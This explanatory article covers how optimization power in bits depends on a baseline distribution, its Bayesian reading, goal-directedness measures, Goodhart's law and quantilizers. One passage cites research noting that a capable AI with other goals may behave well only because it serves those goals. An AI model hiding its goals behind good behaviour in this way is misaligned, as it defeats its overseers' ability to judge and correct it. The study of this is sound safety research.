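# Optimization power and its baseline: how measures of optimization depend on a prior over outcomes, and the repairs proposed

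## What is optimization power, and how is it counted in bits?

Optimization power measures how strongly a process, such as an engineer, a chess program or natural selection, steers the world toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. It is based on how improbable an outcome as good as the one reached would have been without the process, and is expressed in bits, the unit of information theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in two blog posts in September and October 2008. Both posts are now on the discussion forum LessWrong, where much of the later argument about the measure has taken place, a good deal of it in comment threads.

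Computing the number of bits requires a probability distribution that describes the world without the optimization. This is the baseline distribution, also called the prior, the measure or the default distribution. Changing the baseline changes the number of bits, even if the process does the same thing.

### Yudkowsky's recipe

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of about 10^29 atoms, and nearly every other arrangement of those atoms would not be a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do run would suit a human driver less well than the Corolla does. Better cars are possible, but the Corolla's designers still hit a very small target, the set of arrangements at least as good as a Corolla. Yudkowsky proposes measuring the size of that target.

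The recipe needs a preference ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and a measure on the outcomes, which is a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. For a finite list, counting will do. Take the outcome that the process achieved, add up the measure of every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher, and divide by the measure of the whole space. The quotient is the chance that a random selection would have turned out at least as well. A negative base-2 logarithm turns it into bits:

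OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the baseline distribution, and the probability on the right is the *tail probability* of x. A tail probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds one more. Twenty bits correspond to a tail probability of about one in a million, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Random sampling from the baseline would take about that many draws, on average, to find an outcome at least as good.

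Statisticians apply the same logarithm to the p-value, which is also a tail probability. It is the chance, under some hypothesis, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, interprets the bits as coin tosses. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.32 bits and one of 0.01 is 6.64, roughly as surprising as four and seven heads in a row. The logarithm also spreads out small p-values, where small differences matter most. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) gives an example in which going from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits, while going from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only about 0.05.

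Yudkowsky's October post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, repeats the method, including the counting, and adds that the measure should be a "prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". The baseline is then a hypothesis about a world with no optimizer in it, and counting is a special case, correct only if all outcomes are equally likely without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 forum post, uses a default probability distribution even when there are few enough outcomes to count. The formula above follows that version.

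### Eight slots and a ball

Suppose a tray has eight slots and holds a ball. Someone ranks the slots from best to worst, and a robot arm puts the ball in one of them. Without the arm, the ball ends up wherever a thorough shake of the tray leaves it.

If the tray is level, each slot has probability 1/8. The best slot has a tail probability of 1/8 and scores 3 bits. The second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight slots are at least that good, and the fourth best scores 1 bit.

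Now tilt the tray toward the bad end, so that the baseline probabilities, from best slot to worst, are 1/64, 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Or tilt it the other way, so that the best slot has probability 1/2, the second best 1/4 and the remaining six 1/24 each. The bits for each slot become:

| Where the arm puts the ball | Level tray | Tilted toward the bad end | Tilted toward the good end |
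|---|---|---|---|
| Best slot | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Second best | 2 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Third best | 1.42 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Fourth best | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Fifth best | 0.68 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Sixth best | 0.42 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Seventh best | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an arm puts the ball in the fourth-best slot, the same movement and result score 1 bit on the level tray, 3 bits on the tray that tilts toward the bad end, and about a quarter of a bit on the tray that tilts toward the good end. The 3 bits are as much as first place scores on the level tray. An observer who hasn't noticed the tilt will still use a probability of 1/8 for every slot and report 1 bit whichever way the tray tilts.

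The table uses only the rank of each slot. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, and those numbers also determine choices between gambles. Someone who assigns utilities 0, 3 and 4 to three outcomes prefers getting the middle one for certain, at 3, to a fair coin toss between the worst and the best, which averages 2. With utilities 0, 1 and 4 that preference flips, although the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no choice, so only ratios of differences are meaningful (the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way). Yudkowsky's formula needs only the ordering, but therefore cannot reflect how much better one outcome is than another.

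### From outcomes to actions

Most actions do not fix an outcome. They make some outcomes likelier than others, so each action a comes with its own distribution p_a. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average over that distribution:

OP(a) = Σ p_a(x) · OP(x)

Suppose that on the level tray the arm finds the best slot half the time and the fourth best half the time. Its optimization power is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 bits, the same as if it always found the second-best slot. The logarithm has to come before the averaging. Averaging the tail probabilities first (1/8 and 4/8 give 5/16) and then taking the logarithm gives 1.68 bits, which is a different quantity.

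A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* argued for an average of this kind using a puzzle with eight states, six of which tie for last place. The best state counts for 3 bits and the second-best for 2, so a solver that ends in the second-best state with probability p and in the best state otherwise averages 3 − p bits. Three runs that end second, second and best total 7 bits, or 2.33 per run. Because the bits from a single outcome depend partly on luck, a solver that reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, and so has a true average of almost 3 bits, could still produce these three runs.

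In the September post, Yudkowsky had sketched another measure, which ranks all possible plans by expected utility and finds what share of them would do at least as well as the plan in question. If one plan in 64 would, the plan has 6 bits. This measure needs a utility function, because ranking plans with uncertain results means comparing gambles, and it needs a baseline over plans instead of outcomes. It also uses the observer's own probabilities, so, as Yudkowsky noted, an observer will underestimate a planner who knows the odds better.

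Recent work on AI also uses baselines over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution over the best policies available to an agent with no information about its true reward. An "optimization pressure" parameter then sets how far the agent may move from that distribution.

### Adding bits, and what zero means

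Bits add across independent tasks because independent probabilities multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. If the arm has two level trays, there are 64 equally likely pairs of slots. The best slot on both trays has a tail probability of 1/64, or 6 bits, which is 3 + 3. The second-best slot on one and the fourth-best on the other have a joint tail probability of 2/8 × 4/8 = 1/8, or 3 bits, which is 2 + 1.

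Adding the bits from independent tasks gives the right figure for the event "at least as good on both tasks", but not for "at least as good in total", where a good result on one task may offset a poor one on the other. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi (2020) withdrew a claim from their earlier preprints that the bits of independent tests add up to the combined evidence. For example, a result in the top eighth on each of two independent tasks with continuous outcomes earns 3 bits per task, or 6 in total. But chance alone produces a total of 6 bits or more, however they are split between the tasks, about 8 percent of the time, and a tail probability of 8 percent corresponds to only 3.6 bits.

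Additivity also makes the word "power" a little misleading. Solving the same eight-state puzzle ten times counts as 30 bits, compared with 3 for solving it once, even though the solver is no better at it. The total is more like an amount of work done. It also leaves out time and computing resources. Yudkowsky intended this, and suggested measuring intelligence, which he described as efficient optimization, by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Tim Tyler replied in the comments that if nobody counts evaluations or time, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat bits as a measure of cleverness.

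An outcome scores zero bits when its tail probability is 1, which means it ranks at the very bottom. A process that does nothing usually scores above zero, because its outcome is a random draw from the baseline. On the level tray, a random draw averages 1.09 bits, the mean of the eight entries in that column.

With continuous outcomes, such as a distance or a temperature, the average is log₂(e), about 1.44 bits, whatever the shape of the baseline. Greenland derives this for p-values, and the same derivation applies here. A random draw falls in the top tenth of its own distribution one time in ten, in the top hundredth one time in a hundred, and so on, so its tail probability is uniform between 0 and 1. The negative natural logarithm of that probability has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The mean is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Greenland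 and Rafi show that the average for discrete outcomes is the same or lower, which is consistent with the tray's 1.09 bits.

So an idle process scores above zero on average. If outcomes are continuous, it scores k bits or more with probability 2^−k, which for 3 bits is one time in eight. The statistician I. J. Good corrected for this by subtracting one nat from every score, but that makes any score below one nat negative, and Greenland and Rafi preferred to leave the noise in. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimizer takes an initial distribution over world states and a power k. It returns the distribution unchanged when k is zero, so zero means no optimization, and it concentrates probability on high-value states as k grows. But k is an input to this definition, whereas Yudkowsky computes bits from an outcome. Both definitions take the initial distribution as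 an input.

### Entropy, KL divergence and best-of-n

The literature on the measure often uses three more tools from probability theory. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the *entropy* of a distribution is its average surprisal. The level tray has an entropy of 3 bits, while the tray that tilts toward the bad end has 2.47 bits because the ball's resting place is easier to guess. Surprisal differs from optimization power. Every slot of the level tray has a surprisal of 3 bits, including the worst, but only the best slot has an optimization power of 3 bits.

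*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a distribution q and a baseline p it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log₂( q(x) / p(x) )

Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads three times in four. Then the KL divergence is D(q‖p) = 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.19 bits. Swapping the two coins gives 0.21 bits, so the order matters. KL divergence does not depend on preferences. An arm that always picks the worst slot of the level tray and one that always picks the best both diverge from the baseline by 3 bits, though their optimization powers are 0 and 3. An arm that leaves the ball to chance has a divergence of zero and an optimization power of 1.09. In a comment on Yudkowsky's September post, anon15 suggested using KL divergence to compare easy search spaces with hard ones.

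*Best-of-n selection*, about the simplest optimizer there is, draws n options from the baseline and keeps the one that scores highest. If outcomes are continuous, the optimization power of each draw, measured in nats, is exponentially distributed, and the largest of n such values averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In bits, this average is 1.44 for one draw, 2.16 for two, 3.92 for eight and 10.83 for 1,024. Once n is large, gaining another bit requires doubling the number of draws.

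### Where does the baseline come from?

For the tray, we can measure the distribution by switching the arm off, shaking the tray a few thousand times and recording where the ball stops. The result is a *counterfactual baseline*, the distribution of outcomes if the optimizer had been absent or inactive. Nobody can run this experiment on a car industry, a species or a mind acting once in a changing world, but the formula still needs a distribution. The main question about optimization power is where that distribution should come from.

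In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair could write down the tail probability given a prior over future states of the world, but he could not work out how to specify the world "in the absence of" the optimizer. It was unclear whether the matter that composes the optimizer should be gone or present but not acting, what counts as a null action, and whether the optimizer should never have existed. He found it easier to imagine the world without a black-box AI program than without evolution or a forest fire. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says the default distribution may represent one's beliefs about the outcome if one does not act, or if one takes some default action. A commenter on that post thought that finding the default was "the entire problem, basically".

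These readings can give different bit counts even in the tray example, when the tray tilts toward the bad end. If "no optimizer" means that the arm is off, the tilt determines where the ball goes, and fourth place is worth 3 bits. If it means that the arm drops the ball into a slot at random, every slot has probability 1/8 again, and fourth place is worth 1 bit.

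## In what sense is the measure Bayesian?

A baseline distribution describes a world without the optimizer, so it can serve as a hypothesis in Bayesian reasoning, where observers update their beliefs according to how well each hypothesis predicted what they saw. Yudkowsky uses it this way in *Measuring Optimization Power*, interpreting the number of bits as how surprised an observer would be by such a good outcome if no optimization process were present. He concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers.

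Bayes' theorem, written with odds, gives the size of that evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | optimizer) / P(observation | no optimizer)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, and its base-2 logarithm is the evidence in bits. Suppose an observer believes, before looking at the level tray, that the odds are 1 to 16 that someone placed the ball by hand. The observer then finds the ball in the best slot. If anyone placing the ball would certainly choose that slot, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/8, which is 8, and the odds rise to 8 to 16, or 1 to 2. In this case, the optimization power and the evidence are both 3 bits.

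The two numbers agree because this imagined person never misses, and because no slot is better than the best one. Usually they differ.

### The p-value objection

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's reading repeats the fallacy behind p-values, because a tail probability includes all the better outcomes that did not occur as well as the one that did. The commenter wanted to use only the probability of the actual outcome under each of the two hypotheses.

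Optimization power can differ from the evidence that a robot arm, rather than chance, placed the ball. Suppose a clumsy arm puts the ball in the best slot of the level tray 65 percent of the time and in each of the other seven slots 5 percent of the time. If the ball is in the fourth-best slot, optimization power is 1 bit. But the arm puts the ball there with probability 0.05 and chance does so with probability 0.125, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4, which is 1.3 bits of evidence *against* the arm. The best slot gives 3 bits of optimization power but only 2.4 bits of evidence for the arm.

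The commenter's own, more extreme example assumes that any optimizer would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. Taken literally, the assumption rules an optimizer out.

The commenter granted that Yudkowsky's reading might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits, but thought that anyone relying on this assumption should say so. Under that assumption, the reading does work, up to a constant. With continuous outcomes and an optimizer equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits, a 10-bit result has a probability density of 0.01 per bit, compared with 0.00068 by chance. The ratio is about 15, or 3.9 bits of evidence. Each further bit of optimization power adds one bit of evidence, but a result favors an optimizer only if it scores above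 about 6.1 bits. If the range runs from 0 to 1,000 bits, a 10-bit result gives only about half a bit of evidence.

The objection is correct, but a weaker claim still holds. If an optimizer favors better outcomes, in the sense that the likelihood ratio never falls as outcomes improve, then the ratio at the observed outcome can't exceed the ratio for the whole tail. The optimizer's probability of landing in the tail is at most 1, so the ratio for the tail is at most 1 divided by the tail probability. For such an optimizer, optimization power is therefore an upper limit on the evidence.

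### Treating the result as the best of N

To get a likelihood, we need a model of what optimizers of different strengths do. In 2012 a commenter in another LessWrong thread suggested treating the result as the best of N random options, as in best-of-n selection, and inferring N from it.

Let v be the fraction of the baseline that is worse than the observed result, and assume continuous outcomes. The best of N independent draws falls below that level only if all N draws do, which has probability v^N. Differentiating with respect to v gives the likelihood of N:

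L(N) = N · v^(N−1)

Under the no-optimizer hypothesis, N = 1, the outcome is a single random draw and the likelihood is 1 whatever the value of v. L(N) is therefore already the likelihood ratio against that hypothesis, and it is largest at N = −1/ln v. For a result with 10 bits of optimization power, v is 1 − 1/1024, the best-fitting N is about 1,023.5, and the likelihood ratio is about 377, or 8.6 bits of evidence.

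| Optimization power (bits) | Best-fitting N | Likelihood ratio against N = 1 | Evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1,023.5 | 377 | 8.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 386,000 | 18.6 |

The formula also works when N is not a whole number. As scores grow, the gap between the first and last columns approaches 1.44 bits, or one nat. An idle process scores that much on average, and I. J. Good subtracted the same amount from every score. When a score is below about 0.66 bits, no value of N above 1 fits the result better than N = 1, so the result is no evidence of selection.

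The last column still overstates the evidence, because it uses whichever N best fits the result. A Bayesian observer has to assign probabilities to the possible values of N before seeing the result, then average the likelihoods using those probabilities. If N is equally likely to be 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^20, the average for the 10-bit result is about 74, or 6.2 bits of evidence. If the observer is certain that an optimizer would pick the best of 2^100 options, the likelihood is practically zero, which agrees with the 2008 commenter's verdict in the 100-bit case.

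When outcomes are discrete, as with the tray, the likelihood of a slot is the chance that the best of N draws lands in it. For the best slot of the level tray, this chance rises toward 1 as N grows, so the evidence approaches the full 3 bits. The second-best slot is most likely when N = 5, which gives 1.1 bits of evidence, compared with an optimization power of 2 bits. The fourth-best slot is most likely when N = 2, which gives 0.17 bits.

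The same commenter offered a second model, in which the odds of choosing option A over option B depend exponentially on the difference in utility. For options that are equally likely in the baseline,

P(A) / P(B) = exp( λ · (U(A) − U(B)) )

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a higher λ means a stronger preference for better options. The same form appears in models of imperfectly rational choice, where λ is the rationality parameter. The model fails when very high utilities are not rare enough in the baseline, because the weighted probabilities then have an infinite sum. The commenter therefore preferred to weight options by their rank in the baseline (the fraction v) instead of their utility. When N is large and λ equals N − 1, weighting by rank gives almost the same result as best-of-N.

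Neither model supplies the baseline. The commenter acknowledged this and suggested describing a system through a series of simpler ones, each serving as the baseline for the next. For example, optimizer B might resemble the best of N outputs of optimizer A, and optimizer C the best of M outputs of B, but C would not necessarily be much like the best of N × M outputs of A. Likelihood functions are also awkward to communicate. The commenter thought the real criterion was whether a formulation helps people who argue about optimizers reach true conclusions.

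### Inferring the goal as well as the power

So far the observer has known the preference ordering. Without it, almost any outcome could be interpreted as a success. In Yudkowsky's example, someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. How do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? Relative to a preference for that string over all others, the result scores 30 bits.

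His answer draws on Minimum Message Length, a formal version of Occam's razor that judges a hypothesis by the total length of a message containing the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. A description of a mind's goal and power is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. For the coin, describing the goal means spelling out the string, which takes 30 bits and saves 30. Saying that there is a mind at all takes a little more, so the optimizer hypothesis makes the whole message longer.

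Optimization power measures the saving in bits. If a system reliably lands in the top 1/8 of outcomes, a code built on that fact needs 3 fewer bits per outcome than one built on the baseline. Suppose the system's goal takes 40 bits to describe, and the system scores 3 bits on each of a series of independent tasks. The total saving first exceeds the length of the goal's description after 14 tasks, when it reaches 42 bits. A single success therefore seldom justifies attributing a complicated goal to a system, but a short goal that explains many results is soon justified. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit". In his account, some of the evidence is used to establish that an optimizer exists and to infer its target and power, and these inferences should then explain the rest of the evidence.

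Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. A shorter message than the baseline's isn't enough, because if a coin always comes up heads, "the coin always comes up heads" is as good a description as "the coin wants to come up heads". He expects the optimizer hypothesis to be the better description when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but can't predict the system's intermediate steps in detail. He calls this criterion epistemic because a powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. Whether a system still counts as optimizing once its behavior no longer surprises the observer is a separate dispute.

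### What the goal has to beat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a system from its physical makeup. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between the two stances into a Bayesian comparison close to Yudkowsky's test.

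They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path. For the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the device description is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A thermostat is borderline because both descriptions are about equally simple.

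Orseau and colleagues build a weighted mixture of devices and another of agents, give each mixture a prior probability of 1/2, and compare how well the two predicted the system's actions. The mixture of devices is the baseline, and it can fit many regular patterns that pure chance cannot.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four colored balloons. The devices react to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which together give 24 possible situations. The agents head for one of the balloons and choose a suboptimal move at some unknown rate. All four goals start with equal weight, so specifying one takes 2 bits. The results are negative log likelihoods in nats, so a lower number means a better prediction.

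| What the triangle does | Device mixture | Agent mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favors an agent by odds of about 940 to 1. On the slow path to the blue balloon, the agent mixture leads by 11.5 nats, or 16.6 bits. If the baseline were a triangle choosing each of the four directions with equal probability, it would score 66 × ln 4 = 91.5 nats, and the lead would grow to 19.5 nats, or 28 bits. The same 66 steps therefore provide 11 more bits of evidence for a goal when the only alternative is chance. On the random walk, uniform guessing would score 138.6 nats, which is better than either mixture's score.

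The result can also depend on which agents the observer allows. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. Agents with a fixed goal predict this path worse than devices do, with a loss of 92.1 nats against 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals with a small penalty, the agents' loss falls to 30.3 nats, well below the devices'.

For the general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every computable device by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which brings the comparison very close to the message-length test. But a single program can work out what an agent with any given goal would do, and adding that program to the goal turns the agent into a device. The extra length is a constant, so the evidence for agency can never exceed that constant, however long the observer watches. Penalizing slow computations weakens this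 limit, but if planning adds nothing to an agent's description while every computation counts against a device, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal to compensate.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler baseline, a policy that picks every action with equal probability. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much more accurately we can predict a system's behavior than that baseline does if we assume the system pursues a particular utility function. To avoid assuming perfect competence, the paper considers the most random policy that reaches each level of expected utility the system could reach. MEG is the score of whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behavior.

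In the paper's running example, a mouse can go toward a piece of cheese or away from it. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and utility is +1 with cheese and −1 without. For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of expected utility has the exponential form of the 2012 comment. A rationality parameter of ln 2 gives odds of exp(2 ln 2) = 4 to 1 in favor of the cheese, which matches the mouse's 80 percent rate. The average log probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits, is the MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

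If the baseline gives even odds of getting the cheese, getting it counts as 1 bit of optimization power and missing it as 0. The mouse that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time therefore averages 0.8 bits. A mouse that moves at random averages 0.5 bits but has a MEG of zero, so MEG, unlike optimization power, gives no credit for luck. MEG also ignores direction. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time has the same MEG of 0.19 nats, but its optimization power averages only 0.2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random policies would fix this.

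They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The 2008 commenter had asked for this kind of comparison, which MEG averages over the system's behavior. In one experiment, they used a small grid with a cliff along one side, enlarged the goal region from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy for each size. MEG with respect to the true reward fell as the goal got easier, because more policies do well on an easy goal and success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The score stayed high when their algorithm could choose the utility function, because the optimal policies went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the true one predicted them better.

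That search has no penalty for complicated goals. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score relative to its own actions, which is the problem of the 30 coin flips again. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by choosing which variables a goal may refer to, such as positions on the grid but not the moves themselves. They mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. Without one, MEG measures how much a goal improves prediction but ignores how long the goal's description is. The choice of variables can also make the score misleadingly low if a system steers toward something that nobody measured.

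### Disputes and successors since 2025

Nobody has settled how to measure goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, says that goal and belief still need precise definitions that could be used on AI systems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an objective measure is possible.

Part of their case concerns how specifically to describe a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The message-length test partly answers this. A more specific goal takes longer to state, so an observer should adopt it only if it predicts the mouse's behavior better, for example when someone swaps the cheese for another kind. If the mouse never faces such a swap, the data cannot distinguish between the goals, and the choice depends on their lengths in the language the observer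 picked.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a maze where the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as optimal movement. This example is less troubling because, if both moves have the same utility, the most random policy is the uniform one, and MEG is zero whatever the mouse does.

Their broader conclusion is that such measures depend on the model an observer brings, which Orseau and colleagues had accepted from the start by calling their probability subjective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to agency in general, arguing that whether a thermostat has agency depends on the choice of reference frame, including where to draw the boundary around it. This dependence does not invalidate a Bayesian measure, since a likelihood ratio always compares two stated hypotheses, but it does mean that a score is incomplete without its baseline.

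The score also depends on ability, so a weak chess player who badly wants to win will score few bits. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has, comparing what it does with what it can do rather than with chance. On four tasks, most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed by this standard.

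*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable. A system with other goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. In Bayesian terms, if two goals lead to the same actions, their likelihood ratio is 1, so observing more of those actions doesn't change the relative probability of the two goals.

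An earlier alternative, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that holds beliefs about hidden facts and acts optimally given those beliefs. The check does not compare competing predictions or need a baseline, but it also does not give a number of bits.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, returns to description length, but his baseline is counterfactual: the same system with its regulator switched off. He compares the length of the shortest program that reproduces the system's output in each case. If a room's temperature record takes 5,000 bits without a thermostat and 1,000 with one, the gap is 4,000 bits. He proves that when the gap is large, the regulator is unlikely to carry little information about the world it regulates. An upper bound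 on the probability of a particular pairing of world and regulator halves with each bit by which the information they share falls short of the gap.

Ruffini also treats 2 to the power of the gap as evidence for "on" over "off". This ratio compares the probabilities of two different outputs under a single prior, whereas a Bayesian test compares the probabilities of one output under two hypotheses, so it isn't the likelihood ratio that the 2008 commenter wanted. The gap also doesn't depend on a preference ordering, since a thermostat that holds the room at a steady 5 degrees can produce as compressible a record as one that holds it at 20.

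## How is optimization measured in work on Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". AI researchers often turn the law into a claim about the amount of optimization, in which optimizing an imperfect score a little improves the thing it stands for, but optimizing it a lot makes that thing worse. Testing this claim requires a measure of how much optimization has been applied, usually a distance from a baseline distribution.

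### Regressional and extremal failures

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its *proxy*, the measurable score optimized in its place. They describe four mechanisms. In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches states unlike those where people had observed the proxy tracking the goal. In the *causal* form, an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. In the *adversarial* form, other agents exploit the choice of proxy.

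Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law. The paper models selection as a threshold rule, in which someone who can't see the goal accepts every state whose proxy value is at least c. Raising c makes the selection stricter.

For the regressional form, let the proxy be the goal plus independent noise, where the goal and the noise are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The goal averages 1.59 among the top 1 in 32 states by proxy, 2.39 among the top 1 in 1,024, and 3.51 among the top 1 in about a million. Stricter selection keeps raising the average goal value, but the average proxy score of the selected states is always twice as high, because half of it is noise.

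*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". An observer who knows the two variances can halve each score to get a fair estimate of the goal. This correction prevents disappointment but doesn't remove the noise from the proxy, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

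The extremal form often comes from a model that is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the case of fitting a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data, then selecting for states where those terms are large. Suppose the proxy is x, the goal is x − x²/10, and x has a standard normal baseline. Under the baseline, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. But the goal peaks at x = 5, falls to zero at x = 10, and keeps falling as x increases.

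### Why "harder" needs a baseline

In that example, a state with x = 5 has a tail probability of about 3 in 10 million, which is 21.7 bits of optimization power. A state with x = 10 has 76.8 bits. We can therefore say the proxy is safe up to 21.7 bits.

If the baseline has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, proxy and goal still have a correlation of 0.96 and the goal still peaks at x = 5, but reaching that point takes only 7.3 bits. At 21.7 bits, which gives the best possible result under the first baseline, x is now 10 and the whole gain is gone. *Embedded Agency* expresses the same dependence in words when it says that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that "optimizing too hard" leaves the typical behind, since what is typical depends on a distribution.

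Measuring optimization by effort would not require a baseline, but effort is a poor measure. As John_Maxwell pointed out in a comment on a 2019 forum post, a search may take a long time only because it is inefficient.

David Manheim returned to the question in a LessWrong post, *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (Davidmanheim, 2019). He finds Yudkowsky's measure insightful but doubts its practical use. The measure treats optimization as picking from a list of states, whereas gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, moves step by step through a continuous space and never ranks most of it. He writes that a coarse optimizer that finds far better outcomes is clearly more powerful than one that examines a small region in great detail and misses them, but he doesn't know how to measure this difference.

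In the comments, Charlie Steiner suggested measuring how much training narrows the distribution of a network's weights. Manheim replied that this would not allow a straightforward comparison between types of optimization, because the entropy of a distribution over outputs differs from Yudkowsky's count over states. Abram Demski thought the 2008 definition still made basic sense as a measure, though the picture of random search behind it did not.

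Manheim also noted that causal failures may need very little optimization pressure. In his example, someone tries to get as much water as possible into a cup. Overfilling the cup is an extremal failure, while moving it to catch more water and breaking it against a wall is a causal one. Measuring optimization pressure gives little warning of the causal failure.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is an agent with the baseline built into its design. Her post *Another view of quantilizers* motivates this design with the example of paperclip factories. Those that make more paperclips tend to be more useful to their owners, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably quite bad for them. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research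 Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, the baseline might weight each action by how likely a human would be to perform it. At q = 1 the agent imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. The amount of selection is log₂(1/q) bits.

The attraction is a limit on the harm from costs that the utility function omits. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each baseline probability by q so that the total comes to 1. Outside it, Q(a) is zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. For every action, then,

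Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If no action has a negative cost, multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

Suppose people cause a disaster in one action out of 10,000. A maximizer might cause one every time. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/1,024 of people's actions causes one at most 1,024 times as often as people do, or about 10 percent of the time, even if every disastrous action ranks near the top.

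Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best choice for someone who knows only that the average cost under the baseline is small. Her post describes quantilizing as cautious optimization against an adversary who chooses where the utility function is wrong.

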